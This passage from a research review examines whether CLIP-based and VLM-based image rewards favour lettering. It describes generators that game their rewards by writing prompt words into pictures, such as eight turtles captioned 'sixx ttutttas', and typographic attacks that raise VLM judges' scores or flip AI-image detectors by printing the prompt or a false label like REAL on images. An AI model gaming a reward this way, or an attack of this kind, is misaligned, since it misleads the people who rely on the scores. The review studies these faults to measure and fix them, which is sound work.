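Materzyńska and colleagues also tested whether the score caused the lettering. They kept the generator the same and computed the score from CLIP's full vector, from only the spelling directions they had separated, or from only the visual ones. For each version, they generated 1,000 images from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings. They then used OCR software to detect words that filled more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The detection rate with the spelling directions was 54.9 percentage points higher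 than with the visual directions and 25.4 points higher than with the full vector. The rate with the full vector was therefore about 30 points higher than with the visual directions. This is strong evidence that CLIP's response to spelling caused much of the readable text, although two matching letters is a lenient test.

With the full vector, nonsense prompts were more likely than real words to produce lettering. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest this is because a nonsense string gives the program nothing to depict. A prompt that is merely hard to draw might have a similar effect.

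The visual directions left text-like textures in the pictures, though these looked less like Latin letters. Azuma and Matsui saw something similar when they added a learned vector before the noun in the prompt to make CLIP less sensitive to printed names. Their pictures then showed nonsense strings instead of the prompt words. A reward for spelling the prompt explains the readable words, but apparently not every letter-like shape.

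### Eight turtles labelled as six

Black and colleagues found the same shortcut when they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 by reinforcement learning with a different kind of reward. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image when asked a question such as "what is happening in this image?" BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, then measured how much of the prompt the description covered. When trained on prompts that named a number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", presumably for the prompt "six turtles".

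LLaVA uses the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. In the sticky-note test, that encoder favoured the printed word over the object in most photographs. But LLaVA passes the encoder's patch vectors to a language model and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder or cosine score. LLaVA could have read the words and repeated them in its description. The turtles therefore show that a reward from a model that can read text is open to this shortcut, even when the words are misspelled, but they don't show what PickScore would do. Black and colleagues give only this example and no count.

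### Prompt words after training on several rewards

*StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted images in which a generator wrote words from the prompt when the prompt neither requested nor forbade text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did this in 21 images before further training with a method called DiffusionOPD, and in 218 afterward.

DiffusionOPD merges the abilities of several specialist copies of the generator. One had learned to draw the right objects, one to write requested text legibly and one to get a high PickScore. The count is the clearest evidence so far that optimisation can make prompt words appear in images unrequested, but it doesn't show that PickScore was responsible. The text specialist is at least as plausible a cause, because a generator that has learned to copy words from its prompts into pictures may keep doing so when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

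The training method also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues used the DiffusionOPD specialists to train their own model, which repeated a prompt word in 94 images, or 84 with a modified version of the method. It could still render requested text, with an accuracy of 0.899, compared with 0.930 for DiffusionOPD and 0.529 for the original generator. Their model makes an image in 4 sampling steps and the others take 40, which may account for part of the difference.

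The PickScore specialist also became better at rendering requested text, with accuracy rising from 0.529 to 0.629. In a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, PickScore training raised accuracy from 0.588 to 0.678. The object specialists improved nearly as much, to 0.597 and 0.663 respectively, so better prompt-following in general could explain the gains, rather than a specific reward for matching words.

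### The audit of FLUX.2-dev

Ban and colleagues looked for faults in a much larger generator, FLUX.2-dev, which they trained with either PickScore or their own Arena reward model as the preference reward. The Arena model is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model (VLM), and was trained on about five million votes from a public comparison site. Their basic recipe, Stage 1, combined the preference reward with two checklist rewards from a VLM judge. One gives credit for requested content that appears in the image, and the other discourages additions when the prompt is strict.

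They then audited 205 failures of the best Stage 1 model and found two recurring faults. One was a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a different style. The other was garbled or unrequested text. In their example, the trained generator put garbled strings on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text. They don't say how many of the 205 failures involved text, or how often the original FLUX.2-dev produced similar text, so the audit doesn't show how much of the problem came from training.

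The paper doesn't state which preference reward the audited model was trained with, but it was probably the Arena model. Under the Gemini judge that the researchers used to select their models, Stage 1 beat the original generator in 64.2% of comparisons when trained with the Arena reward and 58.1% when trained with PickScore. They also call the Stage 1 model in their examples the "champion", the name they give the Arena-trained model in a formula for merging models. Under a second judge, GPT-5.4, the PickScore version had the higher win rate (61.1% against 56.1%), so this isn't certain. If the audited model did use the Arena reward, its garbled text is not evidence about CLIP-based rewards.

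The runs with only a preference reward would have been more informative about PickScore, but Ban and colleagues didn't report how much text the resulting models wrote. In these runs, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. With Gemini as the judge, the best PickScore-only version won 46.1% of comparisons and the best Arena-only version won 50.7%. Both followed the prompt less well than the original model. This is what one would expect from overoptimisation.

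### How Ideogram 4 lost some of its ability to write

Training can also make a generator worse at rendering text that the user wants. Ideogram 4 is particularly good at this, but Ban and colleagues found that post-training could make it substantially worse. They give no figures and don't name the reward that caused the loss. In the Ideogram runs they report, they added a separate reward for spelling requested text correctly.

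The loss could have happened even if the reward didn't score bad lettering higher. The instructions for filtering training prompts favoured visual descriptions over requests for slides, logos or text overlays, so relatively few prompts may have required the generator to spell. The generator also made its training images at 512 by 512 pixels in 10 sampling steps, compared with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 48 steps in the final tests, so small letters in the training images were probably poor to begin with. If correct letters raised the reward only slightly, the generator could have become worse at lettering while improving at other things.

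### Why would a generator add text that nobody requested?

Several explanations fit parts of this evidence, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions about what the text says and where it appears.

| Possible cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Partial matches with prompt words raise the score | Strings resemble words in their own prompt more than words in other prompts |
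| The reward favours busy or poster-like images | Text comes with titles, borders and decoration, and its spelling matters little |
| Checklist rewards favour recognisable cues | Words name items on the checklist, especially items that are hard to draw |
| The generator already tends to write gibberish | The original generator puts similar strings on similar objects |
| Training on requested text carries over to other prompts | Correctly spelled prompt words appear even without a preference reward |

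Partial matching best explains the CLIP-guided pictures, because the readable words became much rarer when the spelling directions no longer affected the score. It also fits the turtles. Ban and colleagues don't say whether the garbled strings from FLUX.2-dev resembled words in the prompts, so it is unclear whether partial matching fits that case.

There is also some evidence that these scores favour busy images. Ban and colleagues observed that training on a preference reward alone led to generic embellishment. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a CLIP-based preference reward, and got vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. They trained until their quality measures began to collapse, after about 1,200 steps, but don't list unrequested text among the faults. Rewarding striking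 images evidently doesn't always produce noticeable lettering. However, Hong and colleagues used a version of Janus-Pro with only one billion parameters, which may render text too poorly for lettering to raise its score.

Checklists can encourage unwanted additions. One prompt asked for toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on a preference reward and a checklist of requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which would make it easier for the judge to answer that a toy was present. A written label might work the same way, but Ban and colleagues report no such example.

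The generator's own tendencies probably explain much of the result for FLUX.2-dev. Its official guide to rewriting prompts warns that the model produces gibberish on signs, labels and screens unless the prompt gives the exact words in quotation marks. A reward that favours extra detail could lead the model to add more of these objects, and more gibberish with them. The researchers saw no clear reward hacking when they applied the Stage 1 recipe to Ideogram 4, which also suggests that the generator matters, although the spelling reward in the Ideogram runs weakens this comparison.

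The rewriting step complicates any count of unrequested text. Before the tests, a language model expanded each user's prompt following the guide's instructions, which included supplying words for objects that normally carry text. The expanded prompt may therefore have included text that the user never requested. The original generator also received expanded prompts, so a fair count would compare its images with the trained generator's.

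The spelling of the strings would be the most useful clue to their cause. "Sixx" is one letter away from "six", and "ttutttas" can become "turtles" with four single-letter changes, compared with seven for "spiders". One picture is weak evidence, but researchers could make the same comparison for thousands of strings, measuring how far each is from the closest word in its own image's prompt and in prompts from other images. They would need to do this before and after training, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already repeated some prompt words beforehand. If training on PickScore alone brought the strings closer to their own prompts, partial matching would be the likely cause. If it produced more text that was no closer to the prompts, the generator's existing tendencies or a preference for busy images would be more likely.

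To help separate those last two causes, researchers could rescore the images once with the letters scrambled, as Belouadi and colleagues did with diagrams, and once with the lettering removed. If the score fell only when the lettering was removed, the reward would favour the look of text regardless of its spelling. If the score didn't fall in either case, the text would more likely be a by-product of the objects the generator had learned to add.

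## Can these scores tell correct lettering from garbled lettering?

CLIPScore can often distinguish an image that shows the requested words from one with no readable words, but it barely separates the correct spelling from a slight misspelling. As of December 2026, no published test appears to have measured either difference for PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward.

Suppose the prompt is "a café with a sign reading COFFEE". The lettering on the sign can be wrong in several ways, and a score may reflect some of these errors but not others.

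| What the sign shows | Text present | Spelling right | Letters well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE, cleanly drawn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COFEE, cleanly drawn | Yes | No | Yes |
| COFFEE with broken strokes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letter-like scribble | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing | No | – | – |

Whether a score penalises garbled text also depends on which image it is compared with. Suppose a model gives cosines of 0.300 for the picture with COFFEE, 0.298 for COFEE and 0.270 for the blank sign. At a temperature of 100, COFFEE would beat COFEE with a probability of only 55%, while COFEE would beat the blank sign with a probability of 94%. The score would therefore favour misspelled text over no text, with almost no penalty for the misspelling.

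Some credit for a near miss is reasonable when the prompt asks for the word. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes an image generator trained partly with an OCR reward that deliberately gives this credit. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of single-letter errors to letters in the word. If the word is COFFEE, the correct spelling gets 1, COFEE gets 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83 and a blank sign gets 0. The one mistake therefore lowers the score by a sixth of the whole range, compared with a fifteenth for the invented cosines.

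### Why a near miss can score nearly as well

CLIP's training never required it to transcribe text, and recognizing a word roughly was usually enough to match an image to its caption. An encoder that detects "coff" and the word's approximate length would seldom match a photo of a coffee shop to the wrong caption in the batch.

Everything else in the picture also affects the image's single vector. Cups, tables and an espresso machine can bring that vector closer to a prompt about coffee regardless of how the sign is spelled. A missing F in the sign changes only a small part of the evidence for the match.

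Small lettering has a further problem. Many generators make images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which a CLIP model with a 224-pixel input has to shrink before processing. Letters 20 pixels high then have a height of

20 × 224 / 1,024 ≈ 4.4 pixels

A letter of this size is less than a third as high as a patch in ViT-H/14, the model that PickScore and HPSv2 start from. The 14 is the width and height of a patch in pixels. Each patch covers a 64-by-64-pixel square of the original image, enough for two lines of about five such letters each.

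The encoder receives all 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values in a patch, so having several letters in one patch doesn't by itself prevent it from telling them apart. The detail is lost when the image is shrunk. A stroke 2 pixels thick becomes less than half a pixel thick, so the bar that distinguishes an "e" from a "c" blurs into its surroundings. If each letter is 12 pixels wide in the original, "cofee" and "coffee" differ in length by less than 3 pixels after shrinking.

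*TIQA* (Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of lettering in generated images and discarded all cropped lines less than 20 pixels high, because these lacked the resolution for a reliable judgement. A line of text must be about 91 pixels high in the original image, or 9% of the picture's height, to still be 20 pixels high after the image shrinks to 224 pixels. The name over a shop door might be that large, but a menu in the window would be too small.

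Resolution can't explain a failure on large signs. CLIP picked the right typed form of a large printed word from 20,000 candidates about three times in four, though few of those candidates would have differed from the right one by a single letter. Researchers could print COFFEE and COFEE on the same sign at several sizes and compare the scores. If the difference grew as the letters got larger, resolution would be the main problem. If it stayed near zero for large letters, the way CLIP learned to match words would be a better explanation.

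### How often CLIPScore agrees with readers

The most direct comparison with human readers comes from Apple's *TypeScore* paper (Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 118 prompts, each asking for a quotation in a particular style and setting. The prompts averaged 34 words, 12 of them in the quotation. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram generated the images.

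For their own metric, the researchers asked GPT-4o to transcribe each image without correcting mistakes and to mark shapes that matched no English letter. They then compared the transcription with the requested text in three ways and averaged the results. The first comparison counts single-letter changes, the second finds the longest sequence of characters that both share in the same order, and the third finds the best-matching stretch.

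Three to five people judged each of 472 pairs of images. They were told to choose the image with fewer errors in its text, and to treat an image with no text or only unreadable scribbles as automatically worse. A sign reading "COFEE" should therefore beat one that is blank or has only scribbles.

CLIPScore agreed with the judges on text fidelity for 66.3% of the pairs, and TypeScore for 71.1%. Ties didn't count, so guessing would give 50%. On overall preference, CLIPScore agreed with them for 65.8% and TypeScore for 71.3%.

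CLIPScore evidently responds to lettering, but much of its success may come from pairs that are easy to rank. Sampaio and colleagues report that it ranked images correctly when the difference in quality was large and consistently struggled when it was small, as between DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Stable Diffusion XL was far behind the other generators, with an average TypeScore of 0.238 compared with 0.739 to 0.882, and it appears in three of the six possible pairings. If half the pairs included it, a metric that ranked 83% of those correctly and ranked the rest at random would agree with people about 66% of the time.

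TypeScore's lead isn't large either. With 472 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about two points. The lead also depends on the transcriber. With LLaVA-NeXT, a weaker vision-language model, TypeScore agreed with people 39.0% of the time and CLIPScore 38.4%. CLIPScore doesn't use a transcriber, so its figure should have stayed at 66.3%. A different treatment of ties might explain the drop, but the two sets of results are still hard to compare.

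CLIPScore was also at a disadvantage because it compared each image with the full prompt, including the style and setting, while TypeScore used only the quotation. CLIPScore might have done better with the quotation alone.

Comparing strings can agree with people more closely than CLIPScore does. *VISTAR* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined OCR with a count of wrong letters and a count of shared words. The result matched human choices 82.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a vision-language model on the same images. CLIPScore's 66.3% in the TypeScore study came from different images, so the difference between 82.5% and 66.3% doesn't measure how far CLIPScore falls short.

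### When the spelling improves and CLIPScore doesn't

OCR can check spelling on thousands of images. *Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (Lakhanpal, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) compares generators on MARIO-Eval, a set of prompts that ask for short texts. Its figures for the existing generators come from an earlier paper. GlyphControl and the two versions of TextDiffuser are designed to render text, and SA-OcrPaint is the researchers' own addition to TextDiffuser. The word score below combines the share of requested words that appear in the image and the share of detected words that were requested.

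| Generator | CLIPScore | Word score, out of 100 | Images with the whole text correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 27.88 | 0.03 | 0.02% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31.31 | 3.66 | 0.31% |
| GlyphControl | 34.56 | 64.07 | 32.56% |
| TextDiffuser | 34.36 | 78.24 | 56.09% |
| TextDiffuser-2 | 34.50 | 75.06 | 57.58% |
| SA-OcrPaint | 35.70 | 85.70 | 66.95% |

These generators are out of date, but comparing them is still a useful test of CLIPScore. TextDiffuser wrote the whole text correctly in 56.1% of its images and GlyphControl in only 32.6%, yet GlyphControl's CLIPScore was 0.20 points higher. Stable Diffusion XL, which almost never got the text right, scored about 3 points below both. Web images lost a similar amount, 3.5 points, when researchers painted out the words that also appeared in the captions. CLIPScore seems to reflect whether most of the requested words are there, but not whether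 the text is free of mistakes.

Generators differ in more than their spelling, so a better background could have offset worse text in the scores. Lakhanpal and colleagues also repaired misspelt words within finished images, which holds most other things constant. Their method moves overlapping words apart in the planned layout before TextDiffuser draws the picture. OCR then finds the misspelt words, and the generator repaints only those areas. They measured the effect on three sets of 1,000 prompts with longer or stranger texts.

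| Prompts | Word score before and after repainting | CLIPScore before and after repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more words | 0.78 → 0.87 | 37.44 → 37.56 |
| The same with altered words | 0.75 → 0.83 | 37.28 → 37.28 |
| Random uncommon words | 0.68 → 0.77 | 39.23 → 39.23 |

The two unchanged averages may be a reporting error, because repainting alters pixels and should shift an average slightly even if the metric ignored spelling. The first set's average rose by just 0.12 points, which supports the same conclusion without that problem.

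Moving overlapping words apart had a much larger effect. It raised CLIPScore by 0.70, 2.26 and 1.27 points on the three sets, and the word score by 0.14, 0.22 and 0.11. Overlapping words are often illegible, so this step probably made unreadable text readable, while the repainting mostly corrected letters in words that CLIP could already match.

CLIPScore can also be much higher for a model that spells less accurately. On the prompts with random uncommon words, TextDiffuser-2 had a higher word score than TextDiffuser (0.62 against 0.57), but its CLIPScore was 4.7 points lower.

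A smaller comparison also gave mixed results. In *Improving Text Generation on Images with Synthetic Captions*, Koh, Park and Song (2024) asked four generators for images containing "flower", "roses", "aqua" or "you", and used OCR to count wrong characters. For "roses" and "you", the generator with the fewest errors also had the highest CLIP score. For "aqua", the one with the most errors had the highest score. For "flower", Stable Diffusion XL scored higher than the researchers' own model (a cosine of 0.361 against 0.315), although its error rate was 54% against 19%. A picture of a flower could raise the score for that prompt even if the word is misspelled. Koh and colleagues consider the score unsuitable for this task, although four words are too few to show how often it fails.

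CLIPScore seems to give high scores to lettering that is close to the requested words, with little penalty for mistakes. But text that is garbled beyond recognition does score lower than correct text. When researchers scrambled the labels of diagrams with a cipher, most of the diagrams lost about half their score. The test doesn't show whether such garbled text also scores lower than no text.

### Badly formed letters

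A correctly spelled word can still look wrong, with broken strokes, uneven spacing or an extra line through an "E". Koltsov and colleagues studied these flaws separately from spelling. They asked people to rate 10,000 cropped pieces of text from generated images on a scale up to 5, ignoring meaning and spelling as far as possible. Each piece received at least 50 ratings.

To check that people could judge the shape of letters apart from the spelling, the researchers had five generators write "world", the scrambled "wrodl" and the nonsense string "wuzxh". They kept only the crops in which OCR read exactly the requested string. The ratings for the three strings largely overlapped, so raters do seem able to make this distinction.

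The researchers then compared several automatic methods with the human ratings of text quality. CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward weren't among them, but the results suggest how well a score for the whole image might match those ratings. The table shows each method's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Method | Single crops of text | Whole images |
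|---|---|---|
| ANTIQA, trained for this task | 0.942 | 0.842 |
| Confidence of the OCR program PaddleOCR | 0.778 | 0.761 |
| TOPIQ, a general image-quality metric | 0.401 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | 0.891 | 0.447 |

For whole images, the first three methods scored each piece of text separately and averaged the results, while Qwen3-VL received the complete picture. Qwen3-VL's agreement with people fell by half. In a harder test, it had to rank five images made by the same generator from the same prompt, and seeing the rest of the picture evidently lowered its agreement with people. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.060 for complete pictures, 0.181 when the researchers replaced everything except the text with white, and 0.265 when it rated the pieces of text one at a time.

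CLIP-based rewards also shrink the whole image before scoring it, so they are likely to miss many badly formed letters in small text. Image encoders can learn to judge letters when they are given close-up views of text and labels for its quality, which CLIP-based reward models lack. A standard vision transformer trained on rated crops reached a correlation of 0.926 on single crops.

People care about garbled lettering even when they rate the picture as a whole. Among images made by the same generator from the same text-heavy prompt, the average rank correlation between text quality and overall quality was 0.51. A reward model that ignored letterforms would therefore miss something that affects people's choices. Hong and colleagues found that widely used image rewards fail to penalise malformed structures. They studied malformed structures in general, so their result makes it more plausible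 that these rewards also fail to penalise malformed letters, but doesn't establish it.

### What preference training could add

People's dislike of bad lettering should have affected the choices used to train PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, but it is unclear whether the models learned this preference. Su and colleagues point out that two images in a preference pair often differ in style, defects and content all at once, so a model can predict many choices from the general look of the images. To learn spelling, it would need pairs that differ in little else, and such pairs were probably rare. It would be easier for a model to learn to give messy-looking text lower scores.

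ImageReward might have an advantage with lettering because it doesn't compress each image into one vector before comparing it with the prompt. In tests by Su and colleagues, it was better than CLIP at detecting when a caption swapped the attributes of two objects (83.9% against 71.9%), but on one of the two counting tests it was right only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. Checking spelling also requires attention to small repeated parts, such as the two Fs in COFFEE, though counting objects is at best a loose analogy for it.

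PickScore may give some credit for correct text, since training two image generators on it improved their lettering. However, a reward for drawing the right objects improved lettering nearly as much.

### How well generators write now

The best generators of late 2026 rarely misspell a single word on a sign. *UltraText Bench* (2026), published in October, tests a much harder task. Its 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, describe images such as menus, invoices and newspaper pages, with an average of 944 characters spread over about seven areas of the image. A vision-language model called Q-Judger compares each picture with the full list of requested texts and rates fidelity (whether the text is correct and complete) separately from clarity (whether it is sharp and legible), each out of 100.

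| Generator | Fidelity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.23 | 99.52 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 95.90 | 98.68 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 75.77 | 78.31 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 40.75 | 74.41 |
| FLUX.2 [Dev] | 27.86 | 60.81 |
| FLUX.1 [Dev] | 0.93 | 49.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.35 | 18.53 |

FLUX.1's text received almost no credit for fidelity but about half marks for clarity, so badly misspelled text can still look fairly clear. A score that responded mainly to crisp, letter-like shapes would overrate such images. Researchers have recently used PickScore as a reward to train generators including FLUX.1 and a smaller version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so experiments with this reward have often used generators that render long texts poorly.

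The ratings aren't percentages of correct characters, and *UltraText Bench* gives no figures for how closely they match human judgments. Q-Judger gave one image zero for accuracy and completeness even though some of the requested text was visible, and gave another full marks despite damaged small characters. Those errors matter little for the gap between 99 and 1 but could matter when comparing generators with similar ratings.

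*UltraText Bench* discusses CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward without testing them. It argues that their training doesn't require them to transcribe every character, so they can favour an attractive image with incorrect text. This is plausible given the results for CLIPScore, but it remains untested for the other three.

Longer texts are still difficult for many generators. The overall rating of Qwen-Image-2512, one of the better generators with public weights, fell from 86.50 on the easiest English prompts to 42.86 on the hardest, which average about 2,400 characters. Koltsov and colleagues found that people rated the text lower than the overall picture for all ten generators they compared, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. As large signs become easy for generators, more of the remaining mistakes will probably be in small print, where an encoder with a 224-pixel input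 is least able to detect them.

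## Do reward models built on larger vision-language models avoid the problem?

Reward models built on larger vision-language models (VLMs) avoid the problem only partly. VLMs read lettering far better than CLIP does, but in the main study of VLM judges, all eight gave higher average scores to images with the prompt written on them, with small increases for some judges and large ones for others. As of December 2026, no published test appears to have measured this effect for HPSv3 or any other reward model trained from a VLM.

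### Reasons to expect better, and reasons for doubt

CLIP's score can't treat a printed word separately from the thing the word names. A VLM passes vectors for many image patches to a language model, along with the typed prompt. The language model can transcribe the word CAT, recognise it as a label, and judge the animal separately. A user can also give a VLM judge written instructions, such as to ignore captions that the prompt didn't request, while CLIPScore has no input for them.

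However, the patch vectors come from an image encoder, and many VLMs use encoders trained like CLIP. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested VLMs on their sticky-note photographs, and suspect that much of the weakness they found comes from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. VLMs with larger language models tended to resist the written words better, so the language model may partly make up for the encoder. But in a preliminary experiment, a more resistant encoder brought no clear gain with the same language model and training, so the encoder is probably not the only cause.

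The prompt can also lead a reward model built on a VLM to favor images with visible text. To judge whether a picture shows "three flamingos in a meadow", the model receives those words as text. If the same words appear in the picture, they match the prompt exactly, whether or not the flamingos are there. VLMs are also trained on many questions about signs and documents, where reading the printed words is the right way to answer. One generator exploited a VLM-based reward by writing "sixx ttutttas" over a picture of eight turtles.

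### Writing the prompt on the picture

For *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made 500 images with DALL-E 3, 100 each of animals, people, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. They often changed details of an instruction before giving it to the generator, so that many images would not match the original. For example, an image of four flamingos in a rainforest might be paired with an instruction for three flamingos in a meadow. People rated the match at 2.57 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of these images are therefore more like the poor image of a labelled cat than the good one.

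Eight VLMs graded each image from 0 to 5, before and after several edits. Three of the edits added text: the whole instruction, a single keyword such as "Cat", or the label "Reference Image", which names nothing in the scene. Others added a black border or changed the brightness. The instructions described scenes and didn't ask for text, so none of these edits should have raised the score.

Writing the instruction on the image raised the average score for every judge in every domain. The increase was 4.0–7.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.8–12.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 39–110% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. These percentages depend heavily on the starting scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average score for animals rose 110%, from 0.83 to 1.74. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's average for people rose by more points, from 2.72 to 3.73, but by only 37%.

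The table therefore gives the changes in points, averaged over four domains. It leaves out the outdoor scenes because they had no objects to use as keywords.

| Judge | Original score | "Reference Image" | One keyword | Whole instruction | Black border | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.56 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.37 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
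| GPT-4o | 1.01 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.23 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.19 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.26 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.36 | +0.01 | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.96 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 2.95 | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.76 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.75 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.88 | +0.02 | +0.19 |

The "Reference Image" label is a control for text that doesn't repeat the prompt. It hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, while the instruction raised them by 0.20 to 0.26 points. Across all five domains, the instruction raised the score more than the label did in 39 of the 40 combinations of judge and domain. The content of the text evidently affected the scores, not just its presence.

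The label is an imperfect control for the instruction, which was much longer and in smaller type. Writing another image's instruction on the picture would be a better control. The keyword was the same type size as the label and scored higher in 27 of 32 combinations, but usually only slightly. The difference was about 0.1 points for Qwen and less than 0.02 for GPT-4.1, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored the label slightly higher. A single printed word, as on the labelled cat, therefore seems to have little effect on GPT-4.1.

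### How much of the gain comes from reading?

A black border raised GPT-4.1's scores almost as much as the instruction did, and it raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores more than the instruction did. It is therefore hard to tell whether the instruction raised these two judges' scores because they read it.

Part of every gain probably comes from how Hwang and colleagues chose the edits. They tried five positions for each text, seven border widths and 16 brightness settings, then reported the most effective one for each judge and domain. Suppose an edit does nothing, and the average score for each setting differs from the original only by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected gain from the best setting is then

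- 1.16σ with 5 settings
- 1.35σ with 7 settings
- 1.77σ with 16 settings.

A useless edit would therefore appear to help, especially when there are many settings to choose from. The label and the instruction each had five positions, so the difference between their gains is more reliable than either gain alone. On a scale of 5, that difference is 0.08 points (about 1.5%) for GPT-4.1, 0.19 (about 4%) for Qwen and 0.79 (about 16%) for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

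LLaVA-OneVision-7B uses an encoder from Google's SigLIP family instead of OpenAI's CLIP. It still had the largest gain of the eight judges, so the effect doesn't require OpenAI's encoder.

### Comparing pictures and warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini choose between pairs of images, one from the first set and one from a second set made in the same way from the same prompts. Before the edits, the first set won no more often than the second in four of the five domains. After the researchers wrote the instructions on the first set, it won more often in all four. A footnote describes the edit as the most effective one for each domain, which would often have been a border, but the figure and the appendix specify the written instruction. Both sets came from the same generator, so they were probably close in quality, and a modest bias could reverse the result. Best-of-n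 selection also compares images from one generator, so it could make the same error.

The researchers also told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial or stylistic changes that didn't affect the match with the instruction. The gain from the written instruction fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the gain from the keyword from 6.6% to 6.2%. When they asked the judge to reason step by step instead, the gains were 6.0% for the written instruction and 5.6% for the keyword.

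This is weak evidence against warnings in general. The warning didn't mention text, and a judge might not regard the prompt written across a picture as a stylistic change. GPT-4.1-mini was also a poor choice for this test, because its gains may have had little to do with reading the text. A more useful experiment would be to tell GPT-4o or one of the LLaVA models to give no credit for text that the prompt didn't request.

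### Tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced all eight judges. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, repeated part of the experiment with models from the same generation, but on different images. They laid the prompt as translucent text over 750 DALL-E 3 pictures and scored them with several methods. One used the judge prompt from Hwang and colleagues. In another, VQAScore, the score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows what the prompt describes. The table gives scores out of 100, before and after adding the text.

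| Judge | Judge prompt from Hwang and colleagues | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.8 → 85.7 | 63.0 → 70.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.0 → 79.4 | 67.4 → 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 75.4 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 88.1 → 88.2 | 79.2 → 80.0 |

The effect nearly disappeared for Qwen and remained large only for LLaVA-1.5-7B with VQAScore. On the same 100-point scale, the gains in the earlier study were about 15 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 4 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. With the same judge prompt, the changes were now −0.6 and +0.1 points.

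Several differences could explain this. The generator had received the prompts unchanged, so the pictures already scored 80 or more with that judge prompt and had less room to improve. Translucent text may also be harder to read, and the researchers apparently didn't choose the best position for each judge. Written words may matter most when the picture is wrong, which is also when a false gain does the most harm. The border changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by −0.6 to +0.2 points across six scoring methods, which supports the suspicion that the earlier gains from borders came partly from choosing the best width.

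Wang and colleagues argue that the judge relies on the text instead of the picture, because its attention shifts to the lettering. But their attention maps come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the judge prompt from Hwang and colleagues, a combination in which the text added only 0.4 points to the score. Attention can evidently shift to lettering without raising the score much.

In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tested more recent VLMs on a different task, judging whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They then wrote either random words or the wrong answer, such as REAL on a generated image, at the top of each image. The table shows how many of the initially correct answers became wrong, across 1,250 real and 1,250 generated images.

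| Model | Real image, random words | Real image, wrong label | Generated image, random words | Generated image, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 32.9% | 3.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.8, direct answer | 15.8% | 42.4% | 4.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8, with reasoning | 24.6% | 87.1% | 14.6% | 68.8% |

Models from 2026 can still give written words too much weight. Among models that can answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning made the attacks more successful in 42 of 48 comparisons. Larger models weren't safer either. In Qwen3.5, the wrong label changed 57% of correct verdicts on real images for the 4-billion-parameter version and 89% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

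These rates don't apply directly to scoring images against prompts, because the label in this test answers the judge's question, while a word from the prompt only repeats part of it. The visual task is also usually much harder than seeing whether a picture shows a cat. GPT-5.4 recognised only 48.7% of the generated images even without added text, and a model that can't tell from the picture may rely more on a label.

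### HPSv3 and other trained reward models

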